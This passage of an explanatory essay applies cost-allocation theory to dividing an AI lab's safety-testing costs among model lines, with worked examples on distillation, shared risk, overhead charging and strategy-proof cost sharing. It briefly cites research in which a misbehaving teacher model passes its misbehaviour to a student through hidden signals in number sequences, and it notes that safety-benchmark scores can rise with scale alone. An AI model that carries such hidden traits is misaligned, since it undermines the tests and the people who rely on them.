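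The separable-costs method, unlike the Shapley split and the nucleolus, takes account of what the product is worth. Suppose Small brings in only $3m a year after all its other costs. Its Shapley charge of $3.33m would exceed that, even though keeping Small adds nothing to the infrastructure bill. Under the separable-costs method, Small would pay $1.40m and the other product lines would pay the difference.

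The method also needs fewer cost estimates. For ten lines, the lab needs 21 figures instead of 1,023: the total cost, ten stand-alone costs and ten totals that each leave out one line. It also needs ten benefit estimates, which are likely to be less reliable because they depend on what customers will buy.

A method that checks charges only for single participants can still be unfair to several participants taken together. In Sweden, the method charged the same three neighbouring groups 29.80 million kronor, when they could have built their own system for 27.26 million. That excess of 2.54 million is about six times the excess under the Shapley split. One group's charge also fell by 160,000 kronor when the cost overrun was added. Young and colleagues concluded that no method was best, but that this one might be among the worst in terms of fairness.

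### Prices per unit of use

Some costs depend less on which lines take part than on how much each one uses. Live monitoring is an example. Aumann-Shapley prices extend Shapley's idea to such costs by setting a price for each unit. Suppose usage of all the lines grows from zero to its actual level while the proportions between them stay fixed. The price for a line is the average, over this whole path, of the cost of one more unit of its use:

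price for i = ∫₀¹ ∂C(tq)/∂qᵢ dt

In this formula, q lists the actual quantities, t is the fraction of them reached so far, and C is the cost of producing any given quantities. If there are no fixed costs, the sum of price times quantity over all the lines equals the total cost.

Bjørndal and Jörnsten's *Cost Allocation and Pricing in a Supply Chain* (2004) describes a factory that makes 40 units of product A and 200 of product B. Its cheaper machine can make an A in one minute for $1 or a B in two minutes for $3, but it is available for only 400 minutes. On the other machine, an A costs $10 and a B costs $25. The cheapest plan uses all of the first machine's time for B and makes A on the second, for a total of $1,000. Charging each product for the machine it uses would assign $400 to A and $600 to B, although A is on the expensive machine only because B has filled the cheap one.

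Aumann-Shapley prices correct this. Until production reaches ten elevenths of its actual level, everything fits on the cheap machine, and another unit costs $1 for A or $3 for B. After that, another A costs $10. Another B costs $21 because it also moves two As onto the expensive machine, which adds $9 for each A. Averaging these costs as production rises from zero to its actual level gives prices of about $1.82 for A and $4.64 for B. The total charge is $73 for A and $927 for B. A lab could have the same problem if a small model with heavy traffic filled its cheapest monitoring chips and moved other models onto more expensive ones.

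These prices don't change when a lab gives one product two names. Two products that affect costs in the same way get the same price per unit, so splitting Mid into two products would leave its total charge unchanged.

Fixed costs, which include most of the cost of building tests, are harder to include. *Applied Cost Allocation* (Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins, 2016) describes an extension that divides them in proportion to the charges for variable costs. If the invented lab treated its $50m of infrastructure as a single fixed cost and run costs as variable, Small would pay $5m, Mid $15m and Large $30m. Large would pay exactly its floor, so this split is only just in the core. If the specialist tests, which only Large uses, cost $60m, the rule would charge Large only $48m. The lab would do better to divide each layer separately.

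| Way of dividing the $50m | Small | Mid | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley split | $3.33m | $8.33m | $38.33m |
| Nucleolus | $5m | $7.5m | $37.5m |
| Separable costs | $4m | $8m | $38m |
| Aumann-Shapley, infrastructure as one fixed cost | $5m | $15m | $30m |

Bogetoft and colleagues say that economists have recommended Aumann-Shapley pricing almost unanimously for decades, yet companies and regulators have rarely used it. One reason is that it requires an estimate of what every smaller level of output would cost, down to zero. Another is that organisations often spend more than the most efficient cost, and the theory doesn't specify who should pay for the waste.

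Organisations have still used it for shared internal services. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) credit the first application to Billera, Heath and Raanan, who set telephone rates at Cornell University. Their paper, *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978), deals with a service that an organisation buys in bulk and many small users pay for. In *Alternative Methods for Cost Allocation in Stochastic Service Systems*, McLean and Sharkey recommend both Aumann-Shapley prices and the Shapley split for setting user fees at a shared computer centre. The computer centre is probably the closest of these cases to an AI lab's monitoring system.

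### The list of needs

All of these methods depend on a record of what each line needs, and a mistake in that record can change a line's charge more than the choice of formula does. The four methods in the table charge Small between $3.33m and $5m. Anthropic ran agent tests on Haiku 5.5, its small model, and the invented lab might decide that Small needs them too. Three lines would then share the agent-testing layer, and Small's Shapley charge would double to $6.67m.

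The lab would also have to decide whether to record planned or actual use. Salant and Watkins favour planned use for pipelines, because a company decides what to build based on the capacity it expects each customer to need. They warn that ordinary accounts don't record planned use and that it can be hard to reconstruct later. If the lab built the agent-testing layer for Mid and Large, and Small began to use it a year later, Small would pay nothing for the layer under a split by planned use and a third of its cost under a split by actual use.

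## Where does the comparison with ordinary joint products fail?

An oil refinery separates crude oil into gasoline, diesel, kerosene, heavy fuel oils and raw materials for the chemical industry. The products come out together, so the cost of the crude and of separating it is a joint cost in the strict accounting sense. Most standard ways of dividing such a cost depend on what each product sells for. Safety tests have no sale price, and they differ from refining in several other ways. Some of these differences hardly affect how a lab can divide its bill, while others limit what it can learn from the result.

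### How a refinery divides its costs

The split-off point is the stage at which separate products first become identifiable. LibreTexts' *Appendix Joint Costs* gives the example of a company that spends $250,000 in a month on logs and processing before it has separate Grade A and Grade B lumber. The company can divide that sum between the two grades in proportion to their physical quantities or their sales values.

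Some products have no sales value at split-off. According to AccountingTools' *Split-off point definition*, some parts of crude oil need more refining before anyone will buy them. Accountants then use net realisable value, the final price minus the cost of the extra processing. The open-education site SaskOER also describes the constant gross margin method, which sets costs so that every product shows the same percentage profit.

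Suppose a refinery spends $60m on crude and separation to get 600,000 barrels of gasoline and 400,000 of heavy fuel oil. The gasoline needs another $20m of processing and then sells for $80m. The fuel oil sells for $20m without further processing.

| Way of dividing the $60m | Gasoline | Fuel oil |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | $36m | $24m |
| Net realisable value | $45m | $15m |
| Constant gross margin | $44m | $16m |

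If the refinery divides the joint cost by quantity, fuel oil seems to lose $4m. But the refinery can't make gasoline without also making fuel oil, so throwing the fuel oil away would lose $20m of revenue without reducing the joint cost. Net realisable value avoids this problem because it assigns each product a cost equal to 75% of its value, so every product shows a profit whenever the whole process does.

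AccountingTools' *By-product costing and joint product costing* calls joint cost allocations "essentially arbitrary" and of no help to management. It recommends whichever method is easy to calculate and to defend to an auditor.

### Nothing to sell at the end of a test

A safety test has no split-off point, because running it on one model doesn't use it up. The results of each run belong to one model, but customers don't buy them.

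The lab can't use each line's revenue as a substitute for the missing price, because revenue doesn't measure what the tests alone are worth. Customers pay for a model that writes code or answers questions, and testing is only one of the things a lab needs to sell it. If the law or the lab's own policy forbids the release of untested models, all of the revenue depends on the tests, but all of it also depends on the chips and the training. The lab could therefore credit the entire revenue to any one of the three.

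Revenue is an even worse basis for splitting the cost when a test finds a problem. According to Gan, Anthropic states in its share filing that it has delayed releases, and limited who could use new models at first, so that safety measures could keep up. Suppose the invented lab holds back Large for a year because of what the specialist tests found. Small and Mid normally bring in 20% and 50% of revenue. With no revenue from Large, a split by revenue would charge Small $14.3m and Mid $35.7m. Large would be charged nothing in the year when its tests may have done the most good, even though $30m of the $50m went to tests that only Large needs.

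The missing price therefore rules out the methods refineries usually use. It doesn't affect the Shapley split, which requires only costs and a list of what each line uses.

### When a small model comes from a large one

The Shapley split depends on stand-alone costs, which are hard to define for a model that a lab made from another model. The main examples are distilled models, or "students", which learn from the output of a usually larger "teacher". Google trained all the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below this way, using the teacher's next-token predictions, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

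In a more recent case, two models also shared some safety testing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a cheap model for jobs such as translation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes it as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to Pro's documentation for its architecture, training data and safety policies. Google DeepMind ran automated content-safety tests on Flash-Lite itself, and specialist teams attacked it. But for the most severe dangers, Google DeepMind relied on its tests of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because 3.1 Pro hadn't reached any critical capability level and Flash-Lite was less capable, it concluded that Flash-Lite was unlikely to reach one either.

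The cost of testing Flash-Lite alone depends on which of at least three cases we imagine. Google could have the finished Flash-Lite but no test results from Pro, and have to start testing from nothing. It could have built Pro only as a teacher, in which case it would presumably still have had to check that Pro was safe to run. Or it could never have built Pro, and then Flash-Lite would have been a different model or wouldn't have existed. Accounting records can't show which case to use.

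The choice can matter a lot. Suppose Mid is distilled from Large, and the hypothetical lab would have to test Large in full even to use it only as a teacher. Mid then depends on the specialist tests as much as Large does.

| Infrastructure charges | If only Large needs the specialist tests | If Mid needs them too |
|---|---|---|
| Most that Mid should pay | $20m | $50m |
| Least that Large should pay | $30m | $0 |
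| Mid's Shapley charge | $8.33m | $23.33m |
| Large's Shapley charge | $38.33m | $23.33m |

The lab runs the same tests and spends the same $50m in both columns, but Mid's charge nearly triples because the answer to a hypothetical question changes.

Safety training can also pass from one model to another. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), researchers trained two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had learned safe behaviour from the start of its training. They then fine-tuned the students, or trained them a little further, which can weaken safety. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded 11.57% of the time with the smaller student and 11.86% with the larger, less often than with the other teaching methods they tried. The teacher was the smallest of the three models, so some of a large line's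 safety could come from a small one.

A lab can't count on this, though. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The main cause was training the student with a chat template, the standard formatting that separates a user's message from the reply. Using the template only for the teacher did little damage.

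Students can also pick up a teacher's faults. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a teacher with a broad tendency to misbehave generated only number sequences, and a student trained on them began to misbehave too. Testing the teacher can therefore provide useful evidence about the student, but the student still needs its own tests.

A lab can get around the missing stand-alone cost by taking all its models as given and estimating only what it would cost to test each one from scratch, as in the invented example so far. This convention lets the lab calculate the charges, but it ignores whatever Mid gains from Large's existence, so Large's team would have a fair complaint.

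### When one line can bring down the company

A refinery that makes a bad batch of kerosene mostly damages its kerosene business, but some failures are much harder to contain. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) studies companies in which one division's mistake can destroy all the others. Barings, then Britain's oldest bank, collapsed because of a single trader in its Singapore branch. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen went bankrupt largely because of how its Houston office handled Enron's audits.

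Heal and Kunreuther compare such companies to a computer network, where a virus that enters through one machine can damage every other. If nobody else on a very large network has protection, protecting one machine is worth almost nothing, because the virus will get in anyway. Airlines that pass luggage to one another have a milder problem, since a bomb in a suitcase can destroy only one plane. Even when no other airline checks bags, an airline that does can still get about 63% of the benefit it would have without the risk from others.

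An AI lab is more like the network. Suppose it has two model lines, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs the company 100. Testing a line cuts that chance to 2%. The loss is 100 whether one line fails or both do, because the company can only be ruined once.

| Lines tested | Chance of disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19% | 19 |
| One | 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8% | 11.8 |
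| Both | 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96% | 3.96 |

Testing the first line is worth 7.2, and testing the second is worth 7.84. Testing a line removes an 8% chance of losing 100, but this only helps if the other line doesn't cause the disaster anyway:

value of testing a line = 8 × chance that the other line causes no disaster

That chance is 90% if the other line is untested and 98% if it is tested.

The difference is small, but it can reverse a decision. If each test costs 7.3, the expected loss plus the cost of testing is 19 with no tests, 19.1 with one and 18.56 with two. A manager who considers one line at a time, and assumes that the other will stay untested, would reject both tests, even though the lab would be better off buying both. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found this pattern over a wide range of costs and risks. When all the participants are identical, the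 stable outcomes are that everyone invests in protection or no one does. In the example, head office could move the lab from no tests to two by requiring just one, because the second would then be worth more than it costs.

The effect is much larger when the lab has more lines. With ten such lines, testing one would be worth 3.1 if the other nine were untested and 6.7 if all nine were tested.

The two tests in the example have no cost in common, so any sensible rule for dividing the total cost charges each line 7.3. But whether either line's test is worth 7.3 depends on what the lab does with the other, which the division doesn't show.

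The sums also change if the risks aren't independent, as may happen when one model is distilled from the other. Suppose either both models have a dangerous fault or neither does. The expected loss without testing is then 10 rather than 19. If a test of either model lets the lab fix both, the first test cuts the loss to 2 and the second is worth nothing.

A refinery's customers pay for the gasoline they use, but most of the people a safety test protects pay the lab nothing. People outside a company can lose far more in a disaster than the company does. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Suppose a disaster in the example costs outsiders 400 on top of the lab's 100. Testing both lines then prevents an expected loss of 75.2, of which the lab would have borne only 15.04. If each test cost 20, a lab that counted only its own losses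 would buy neither, although the two together would prevent almost twice as much harm as they cost.

Even the fear of ruin may not make a division careful. Kunreuther told Knowledge at Wharton that divisions may be reluctant to pay for protection against a very large accident because they know everyone will share the cost. He favoured combining outside inspections with insurance. Low-risk divisions would volunteer for inspection to get a cheaper premium, so the regulator could concentrate on the rest.

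### When a test also makes the model better

A lab can't divide the cost of safety work until it has decided which work counts as safety work. Uncertainty about what counts makes safety spending hard to measure and also affects who should pay for it.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models on safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with general ability and training compute. A lab could therefore improve its safety scores just by training a bigger model. This correlation doesn't show that running the tests makes a model more capable, but building them can do so indirectly, for example if engineers use the invented lab's agent-testing layer to find out where their agents get stuck and then train the agents to do better.

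*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes capability and alignment work as "not canonically distinguishable", and gives research into how models work internally as an example that serves both. It proposes a fund that would support only projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a set limit. That limit would be useful for screening grants, but it wouldn't divide a shared cost between alignment and capabilities, because a project just under the limit would still be partly capability work.

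Cost-allocation theory can handle the overlap simply by treating capability research as another user. The researchers' share of the cost of the $10m agent-testing layer should depend on whether they need it.

| Who needs the agent-testing layer | Small | Mid | Large | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid and Large | $3.33m | $8.33m | $38.33m | $0 |
| Mid, Large and capability research | $3.33m | $6.67m | $36.67m | $3.33m |
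| Capability research only; the tests reuse it | $3.33m | $3.33m | $33.33m | $10m |

The last row assumes the researchers would have built the layer anyway and let the safety team use it for free. Each team has a reason to claim the other would have built it. Records could help settle the question, but labs may not have them. Anthropic assesses its computing needs "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to Gan, and its estimate of safety's share of research compute relied on best-effort labels.

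Accountants sometimes treat a minor product as a by-product and subtract its revenue from the cost of the main one. A lab could likewise subtract the value of any capability gains from the cost of its safety programme. But a more capable agent may need harder tests, so the gains could also raise the programme's cost, whereas selling kerosene doesn't make gasoline more expensive to refine.

### When the first model pays for everyone

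A refinery's products emerge together, whereas AI models appear months or years apart, and a lab can reuse tests it built for earlier models on later ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the company tested the older model for severe dangers and found that it reached none of the capability levels the company tracks. The company judged that the new model had no meaningful new abilities in those areas and relied on the older model's results. It repeated the cheaper automated tests, and the new model did 5.4 percentage points worse on one of them, which covers safety across languages. Reviewers found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious.

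If Google DeepMind charged each model for the tests it required at the time, 3.7 Flash would be charged for the assessment of severe dangers and 3.8 Flash for almost none of it. The usual remedy is to spread the cost over all the models that will use a test. If a test costs $12m to build and lasts for four models, each is charged $3m. But nobody knows in advance how long a test will last. If models get so good that the lab has to retire the test after two, it has charged only $6m and has no models left to charge for the other $6m. Dividing the cost again whenever a model joins would be more accurate, but the lab would have to give refunds to teams that might already have closed their budgets.

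Teams may also wait for someone else to go first. Heal and Kunreuther found that one company's research effort makes it less attractive for others to try, whereas protection has the opposite effect. Suppose two teams could each spend 4 on a new automated grader, with a 50% chance of success, and a working grader would be worth 10 to each of them. If only one team tries, its expected gain is 5, which is more than the 4 it spends. If the other team is also trying, a team's own attempt matters only when the other's fails, so its expected gain falls to 2.5, and each team would rather let the other do it.

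*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competing companies probably do too little of the more exploratory safety research, because safety research has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. The problem is easier to solve within one lab, because management can assign the work to one team and pay for it.

### Runways and dams

Runways and dams don't have split-off points either, yet engineers and economists have been dividing their costs for decades. The same dam can hold back floods, store water for farms and drive turbines, and flood protection has no market price. The separable-costs method uses estimated benefits in place of prices, and the Shapley split of a runway's cost doesn't need prices.

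This answers the objection about sale prices well. It also deals reasonably well with set-up costs, since an airport can recover the cost of a runway over many years from planes that nobody had designed when it opened. Dams offer a parallel for capability spillover, because electricity earns money and flood protection usually doesn't, but both can be counted as users of the same wall.

The comparison with a shared runway is weaker for distilled models. Small planes would exist without large ones, so an engineer can calculate what a runway for small planes alone would cost. To calculate what evaluating Flash-Lite alone would cost, someone must first decide what to assume about Pro.

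Flood defences have interdependent risks somewhat like those of the two model lines, because strengthening one section of an embankment does little good if the river can break through the next. But engineers decide how high to build without considering how the cost will be divided. The US Flood Control Act of 1936 required federal flood projects to have benefits greater than their costs, whoever received the benefits. How to divide a dam's cost among its purposes was a separate question.

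Dodgson and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. They describe cost allocation as a means to an end, so whether a split is correct depends on its purpose, and for some purposes there is no need to divide the common costs.

Tracing costs to the lines that cause them withstands all of these objections. Activity-based costing, a method that Dodgson and colleagues discuss, works out what each activity costs and which services require it. They quote two economists who argued in 1994 that a large, well-resourced utility should have very few costs it can't trace this way. Of the invented lab's $70m, only the $20m of shared infrastructure requires a formula. The lab needs the traced costs to see what it would save by dropping Large, and that saving doesn't depend on which formula it picks. If Mid is a distilled version of Large, the lab also has to decide whether it would still need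 Large as a teacher.

A good split of the cost can't tell a lab how much safety to buy. If the invented lab cut every part of its infrastructure by half, the Shapley charges would fall to $1.67m, $4.17m and $19.17m and would still pass all of Faulhaber's tests. Even a lab that did no testing could split its cost of zero fairly. To choose how much to test, a lab has to estimate the expected loss under each combination of tests it might buy, including losses to people outside the company, and compare the reduction in expected loss with the cost of the whole combination.

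## How does the way the cost is charged change how much testing is done?

Suppose the invented lab has already spent this year's $50m on infrastructure, and Mid's team is deciding whether to run one more set of tests on a new version of its model. The tests will cost another $0.2m, so the lab should run them if the results are worth more than that. Whether the lab has billed Mid for $8m or $25m of the $50m shouldn't affect the decision, because that money is already spent.

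If the lab judges managers on their budgets, the amount of testing can depend on how much a team saves by testing less. For example, if Mid's manager has to pay $0.7m for a run that costs the lab $0.2m, the manager will probably turn it down even if it's worth $0.5m. The lab then saves $0.2m but loses $0.5m. A fixed bill wouldn't have this effect, however unfair it was, because turning down the run wouldn't reduce the bill.

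### Why companies charge for overhead at all

Most companies nevertheless bill their divisions for shared overhead. The accounting researcher Jerold Zimmerman tried to explain why in *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (1979). Managers may spend company money on things they enjoy, such as a bigger office or more staff than they need, and head office often can't tell this apart from necessary spending. Zimmerman suggested that charging managers for overhead works like a lump-sum tax, leaving them less to spend on these things.

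*Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation* (Cohen and Loeb, 1987) describes two objections to this idea. Managers who lose their perks may look for other jobs, and such a tax isn't really connected to the cost of a shared service. The invented lab could get the same effect by cutting every team's budget by $5m. A team short of money might also cut its optional tests before it cuts spending on its office.

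Zimmerman's other argument fits safety testing better. A shared service has costs that are hard to see in the accounts, such as delays and worse service when too many people use it. Suppose the lab's red team is fully booked, and each extra request adds $0.2m to the accounts but also delays another team's release, at a cost of $0.5m. The true cost of the request is $0.7m, so a charge of $0.7m would be right, even if an accountant had arrived at it by dividing up the cost of infrastructure.

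Whether overhead is a good stand-in for these hidden costs depends on how expensive it is to expand the service. *Cost Allocation and Opportunity Costs* (1987) models a service department whose capacity costs

C(s) = a × s^α

where s is the number of people or machines that handle requests and a is a constant. If α is close to 1, doubling the capacity nearly doubles its cost, and a share of the fixed cost is a good approximation of what one user costs the others. If α is close to 0, extra capacity is almost free, and the paper recommends charging users only for variable costs.

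An AI lab has some services whose cost rises with use and others whose cost is mostly fixed. Doubling the number of biologists on a red team roughly doubles the cost, so it could be reasonable to include overhead in the price of their time. A finished test suite can serve ten models as well as three, so adding the cost of building it to the price of each run would only discourage its use.

Later theoretical work mostly supports Zimmerman, within limits. *Cost Allocation Revisited* (1989) considers a manager who has to choose a computer system's size before knowing how much people will use it, and supports Zimmerman's claim provided that users can report their needs anonymously. Cohen and Loeb describe a company in which only the division managers know how profitable their divisions could be and how hard they are working. Managers who get a central product for free ask for too much of it.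 Cohen and Loeb prove that some system of charges makes both the company and its managers better off, partly by encouraging managers to work harder. But their practical method recovers the full cost only approximately, and they note that full-cost charges are not necessarily the best ones.

There is less evidence from real companies. *Cost Allocation in Practice*, a set of lecture slides based partly on Zimmerman's textbook, cites a 2021 study by Samuels in which firms performed better after they were forced to adopt cost accounting systems. This suggests that better cost records are useful, but not that billing for overhead caused the improvement.

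### Four ways to pay for a test run

The invented lab could pay for all testing centrally, charge each team a fixed yearly levy, bill teams for the direct cost of each run, or bill them a price per run that includes overhead. To compare these, suppose the teams could make up to 150 runs a year. Sixty of the runs are worth $1m each, 20 are worth $0.75m each, 20 are worth $0.5m each, and the last 50 are worth $0.05m each. Each run costs $0.2m, so the lab should make the first 100 and skip the rest. It would spend $70m on testing worth $85m.

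If head office pays for everything, runs are free to the teams, so they ask for all 150. The last 50 cost $10m and are worth $2.5m. Head office could refuse those requests, but it would need to know which runs were not worth running, and the model teams often know this better. A fixed levy that covers the whole bill has the same problem, because one more run still costs a team nothing.

If teams pay $0.2m per run, they choose exactly the 100 runs worth making. The charges bring in $20m, and the lab must cover the other $50m from the central budget or with a levy.

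If the lab adds overhead to the price, a run costs $0.7m at first, and the teams drop the runs worth $0.5m. The lab then has to spread the same $50m over fewer runs, so the price rises.

| Runs | Price per run | What the teams do next |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $70m ÷ 100 = $0.7m | drop 20 runs worth $0.5m each |
| 80 | $66m ÷ 80 = $0.825m | drop 20 runs worth $0.75m each |
| 60 | $62m ÷ 60 = $1.03m | drop 60 runs worth $1m each |

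The teams end up with no tests, although the programme was worth $15m more than it cost. A real lab would presumably prevent this by making some tests compulsory. But even if the 60 most valuable runs are compulsory, the other 40 are not done, which saves the lab $8m but loses it results worth $25m.

Accountants call this a death spiral, and *Cost Allocation in Practice* describes a real one involving corporate jets. Flight departments used to charge other departments only for fuel and landing fees. When business was bad, companies added pilots' salaries, maintenance, hangars and insurance to the price to discourage flying. Fixed costs rose from about half of the total when the jets were fully used to 85% as people flew less. If the other costs were proportional to flying hours, use must have fallen by about 82% and the cost per hour must have more than tripled. The price sometimes came close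 to that of chartering a jet.

Model teams can't leave the lab's testing programme, but some could hire outside evaluators if the lab allowed it. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture shows what can happen when departments are free to buy elsewhere. Five departments share a $100,000 service equally, at $20,000 each. One can get the service outside for $18,000, so it leaves, and the charge to each remaining department rises to $25,000. Another leaves for a $22,000 outside service, and the charge rises to $33,333. The last three can each buy the service outside for $30,000, so they leave too. The company now spends $130,000 to replace a service that cost $100,000.

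The trouble starts because the equal split charges one department more than its stand-alone cost. If the company had charged that department $17,000, the next $21,000 and the other three $20,667 each, no department would have had a reason to leave. The ceiling from Faulhaber's tests can therefore be useful inside a company too, if teams can go elsewhere.

A lab that wants to include overhead in the price could at least calculate it from planned use. If it built the infrastructure for 100 runs, it would keep the price at $0.7m per run even when teams made only 80, and head office would cover the $10m shortfall. The teams would still drop the 20 runs worth $0.5m each, but they would keep those worth $0.75m. *Efficient Cost Allocation* (Ray and Goldmanis, 2012) argues more generally that an efficient rule must reflect how the company's costs behave. It finds that losses from linear rules, which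 charge in fixed proportion to use, grow with the size of the company.

### What a fixed levy depends on

A levy combined with a charge of $0.2m per run gives the best result in the example, but only if teams can't reduce the levy by testing less. If the lab bases the levy on last year's runs, a team that skips a run this year pays less next year. The levy then has much the same effect as adding overhead to the price, but a year later.

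The Shapley split has a similar weakness, because it depends on which tests each line needs. Mid's charge is $8.33m if it needs the agent-testing layer and $3.33m if it doesn't, so its manager would have a strong reason to argue that Mid isn't an agent. The central safety team, or someone else with no stake in Mid's budget, should therefore decide which tests each line needs.

Some charging rules also give teams a reason to wait. In the 1980s and early 1990s, IBM typically charged the whole cost of developing a new technology to the first business that used it, and later users got it for free. IBM claimed for years that its personal computer business was profitable. In 1992, as it moved away from this system, it disclosed that the business was unprofitable. If the invented lab charged for new tests in the same way, Large would probably pay for most of them because it tends to need them first.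 Small would look more profitable than it was, and every team would have a reason to wait for another team to use a new test first.

A small change in how a company divides its costs can greatly change the price of using a service. In another example from *Cost Allocation in Practice*, a telephone department and an IT department serve each other as well as two manufacturing divisions. The company can pass on either department's costs first. The choice changes each division's total bill by only about $27,000, less than 1% of the $8m the company is dividing. But one telephone is priced at $741 if the telephone department goes first and $1,793 if IT does, so divisions might keep far fewer phones if IT goes first. A lab's safety team and computing team may also use each other's services. The total bills for their services could look fair to everyone even if the price of a test run was far too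 high.

The lab also has to decide how much capacity to build, and teams that don't pay for reserved capacity may ask for more than they need. Magee and Balachandran (1987), in *On the Allocation of Fixed and Variable Costs from Service Departments*, study charges that encourage both sensible use and honest forecasts. For example, the lab could charge $0.2m for each red-team session a team reserves and $0.3m for each extra session, and refund only $0.1m for each reserved session the team doesn't use. A team that expects to need 30 sessions would do best to reserve 30.

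Managers sometimes avoid even a free test because a bad result could delay the release. Magee (1988), in *Variable Cost Allocation in a Principal/Agent Model*, found that it can be best to pay managers more when they use more of a central resource. A lab could apply this to testing by giving teams a bonus for optional tests. It would have to choose carefully which tests qualify, since teams could otherwise collect the bonus by running easy ones.

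### How labs fund their safety teams

No public evidence shows how any frontier lab funds its central safety team or whether any lab charges model teams for tests. Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute doesn't show whose budget paid for that compute. The company has a single pool of chips, so a safety team's place in the queue for chips may matter more than its budget.

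OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). It isn't clear whose budget the extra compute comes from. Suppose a research team has 120 units of compute and must use some of them for its own monitoring. It would have 100 left for research, and could gain up to 20 more by persuading someone that its project doesn't need monitoring. If the compute for monitoring comes from a central budget instead, the team has no such reason to avoid monitoring, but also no reason to limit how much compute its monitoring uses.

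Central funding wouldn't guarantee that the safety team gets enough. OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, but according to Leike, the team still struggled to get it. A single safety budget may also be easier to cut than many small charges spread across the company.

The computing logs that Dean and Larsen propose would show who ordered a test run, but outsiders would still need the lab's internal accounts to find out who paid.

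### Buying a test suite that every line can use

Besides choosing how often to use existing infrastructure, the teams may also have to agree on whether to build something new. Suppose a new test suite costs $7m and is worth $2m to Small, $3m to Mid and $4m to Large. No team would buy it alone, but it is worth $9m to the lab as a whole.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that the right amount of a public good depends on the sum of what it is worth to all its users. The lab should therefore buy the suite if

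benefit to Small + benefit to Mid + benefit to Large ≥ cost

which is true here, since 2 + 3 + 4 is more than 7.

If the lab can choose the size of the suite, it should keep adding tests until the next one is worth as much to all the lines together as it costs. Suppose each test costs $90,000 to build. The first is worth about $40,000 to Small, $60,000 to Mid and $80,000 to Large, and each value falls by $1,000 with every test added. The lab should then build 30 tests, because another one would be worth $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000 to the three lines, or $90,000 in total. A team that had to pay the full price alone wouldn't build any, because even the first test is worth at most $80,000 to a single line.

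Cohen and Loeb applied this idea to companies in an earlier paper (1982). They showed that divisions can in principle choose the right amount of a shared input when the company charges them its full cost. But they thought this was unlikely in practice because of free riding, where each division hopes the others will pay. They also found that cost splits based on game theory may not lead to the right amount. The Shapley split can divide the cost of a suite once the lab has bought it, but that doesn't mean the teams would have agreed to buy it.

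### Charging each team according to its benefit

If the lab split the $7m equally, each team would pay $2.33m. Small would refuse, because the suite is worth only $2m to it. If the lab charged in proportion to benefit instead, every team would pay less than the suite is worth to it.

| | Small | Mid | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $2m | $3m | $4m | $9m |
| Equal split | $2.33m | $2.33m | $2.33m | $7m |
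| In proportion to benefit | $1.56m | $2.33m | $3.11m | $7m |

Charging teams different prices can settle disagreements about how many tests to run. If the three teams split the cost of each $90,000 test equally, at $30,000 each, Small would want 10 tests, Mid 30 and Large 50. If Small instead paid $10,000 per test, Mid $30,000 and Large $50,000, all three would want 30 tests.

Head office has to ask the teams what the suite is worth to them, and their charges depend on the answers, so a team can gain by understating the benefit. If Small claims a benefit of $0.5m instead of $2m, the claims still add up to $7.5m, so the lab buys the suite and charges Small only $0.47m, over $1m less than if it had told the truth. But if Large also claims $3m instead of $4m, the total falls to $6.5m, the lab doesn't buy the suite, and everyone is worse off.

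### Cost sharing that makes lying useless

A cost-sharing method is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting what the service is worth to it. In *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, Moulin and Shenker (2001) proved that such a method can't both cover the cost exactly and always make the efficient choice of whom to serve. Their proof covers services that each participant either gets or doesn't, with costs that meet the condition under which the Shapley split is always in the core. The cost of a test suite meets that condition.

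One strategy-proof method, which Dobzinski and Ovadia describe in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, serves the largest group in which every member is willing to pay its Shapley charge. In the example, the lab first offers the suite to all three teams at $2.33m each, and Small declines. It then offers the suite to Mid and Large at $3.5m each, and Mid declines. Large would now have to pay the whole $7m for a suite worth $4m to it, so it declines too, and the lab doesn't buy the suite.

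Lying wouldn't help any of them. Small could get the suite by claiming that it was worth $3m, but would then pay more than the suite is really worth to it. Even a group of teams can't gain by coordinating their lies, and the charges always cover the cost when the lab buys. Moulin and Shenker found that, among methods with these properties, the Shapley version has the smallest worst-case loss. For a $7m suite and three teams, that loss is almost $5.83m. It occurs when the suite is worth just under $2.33m, $3.5m and $7m to the teams, because each narrowly declines and the lab doesn't buy a suite worth nearly $12.83m to the three teams combined.

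Another strategy-proof method always makes the efficient choice but may not cover the cost. If the other teams' benefits add up to less than the $7m, a team pays the difference. The suite is worth $5m to Small and Mid together, so Large pays $2m. It is worth $6m to Small and Large, so Mid pays $1m. Small pays nothing, because the benefits to Mid and Large add up to $7m. Each charge depends only on what the other teams report, so a team can't lower its charge by lying.

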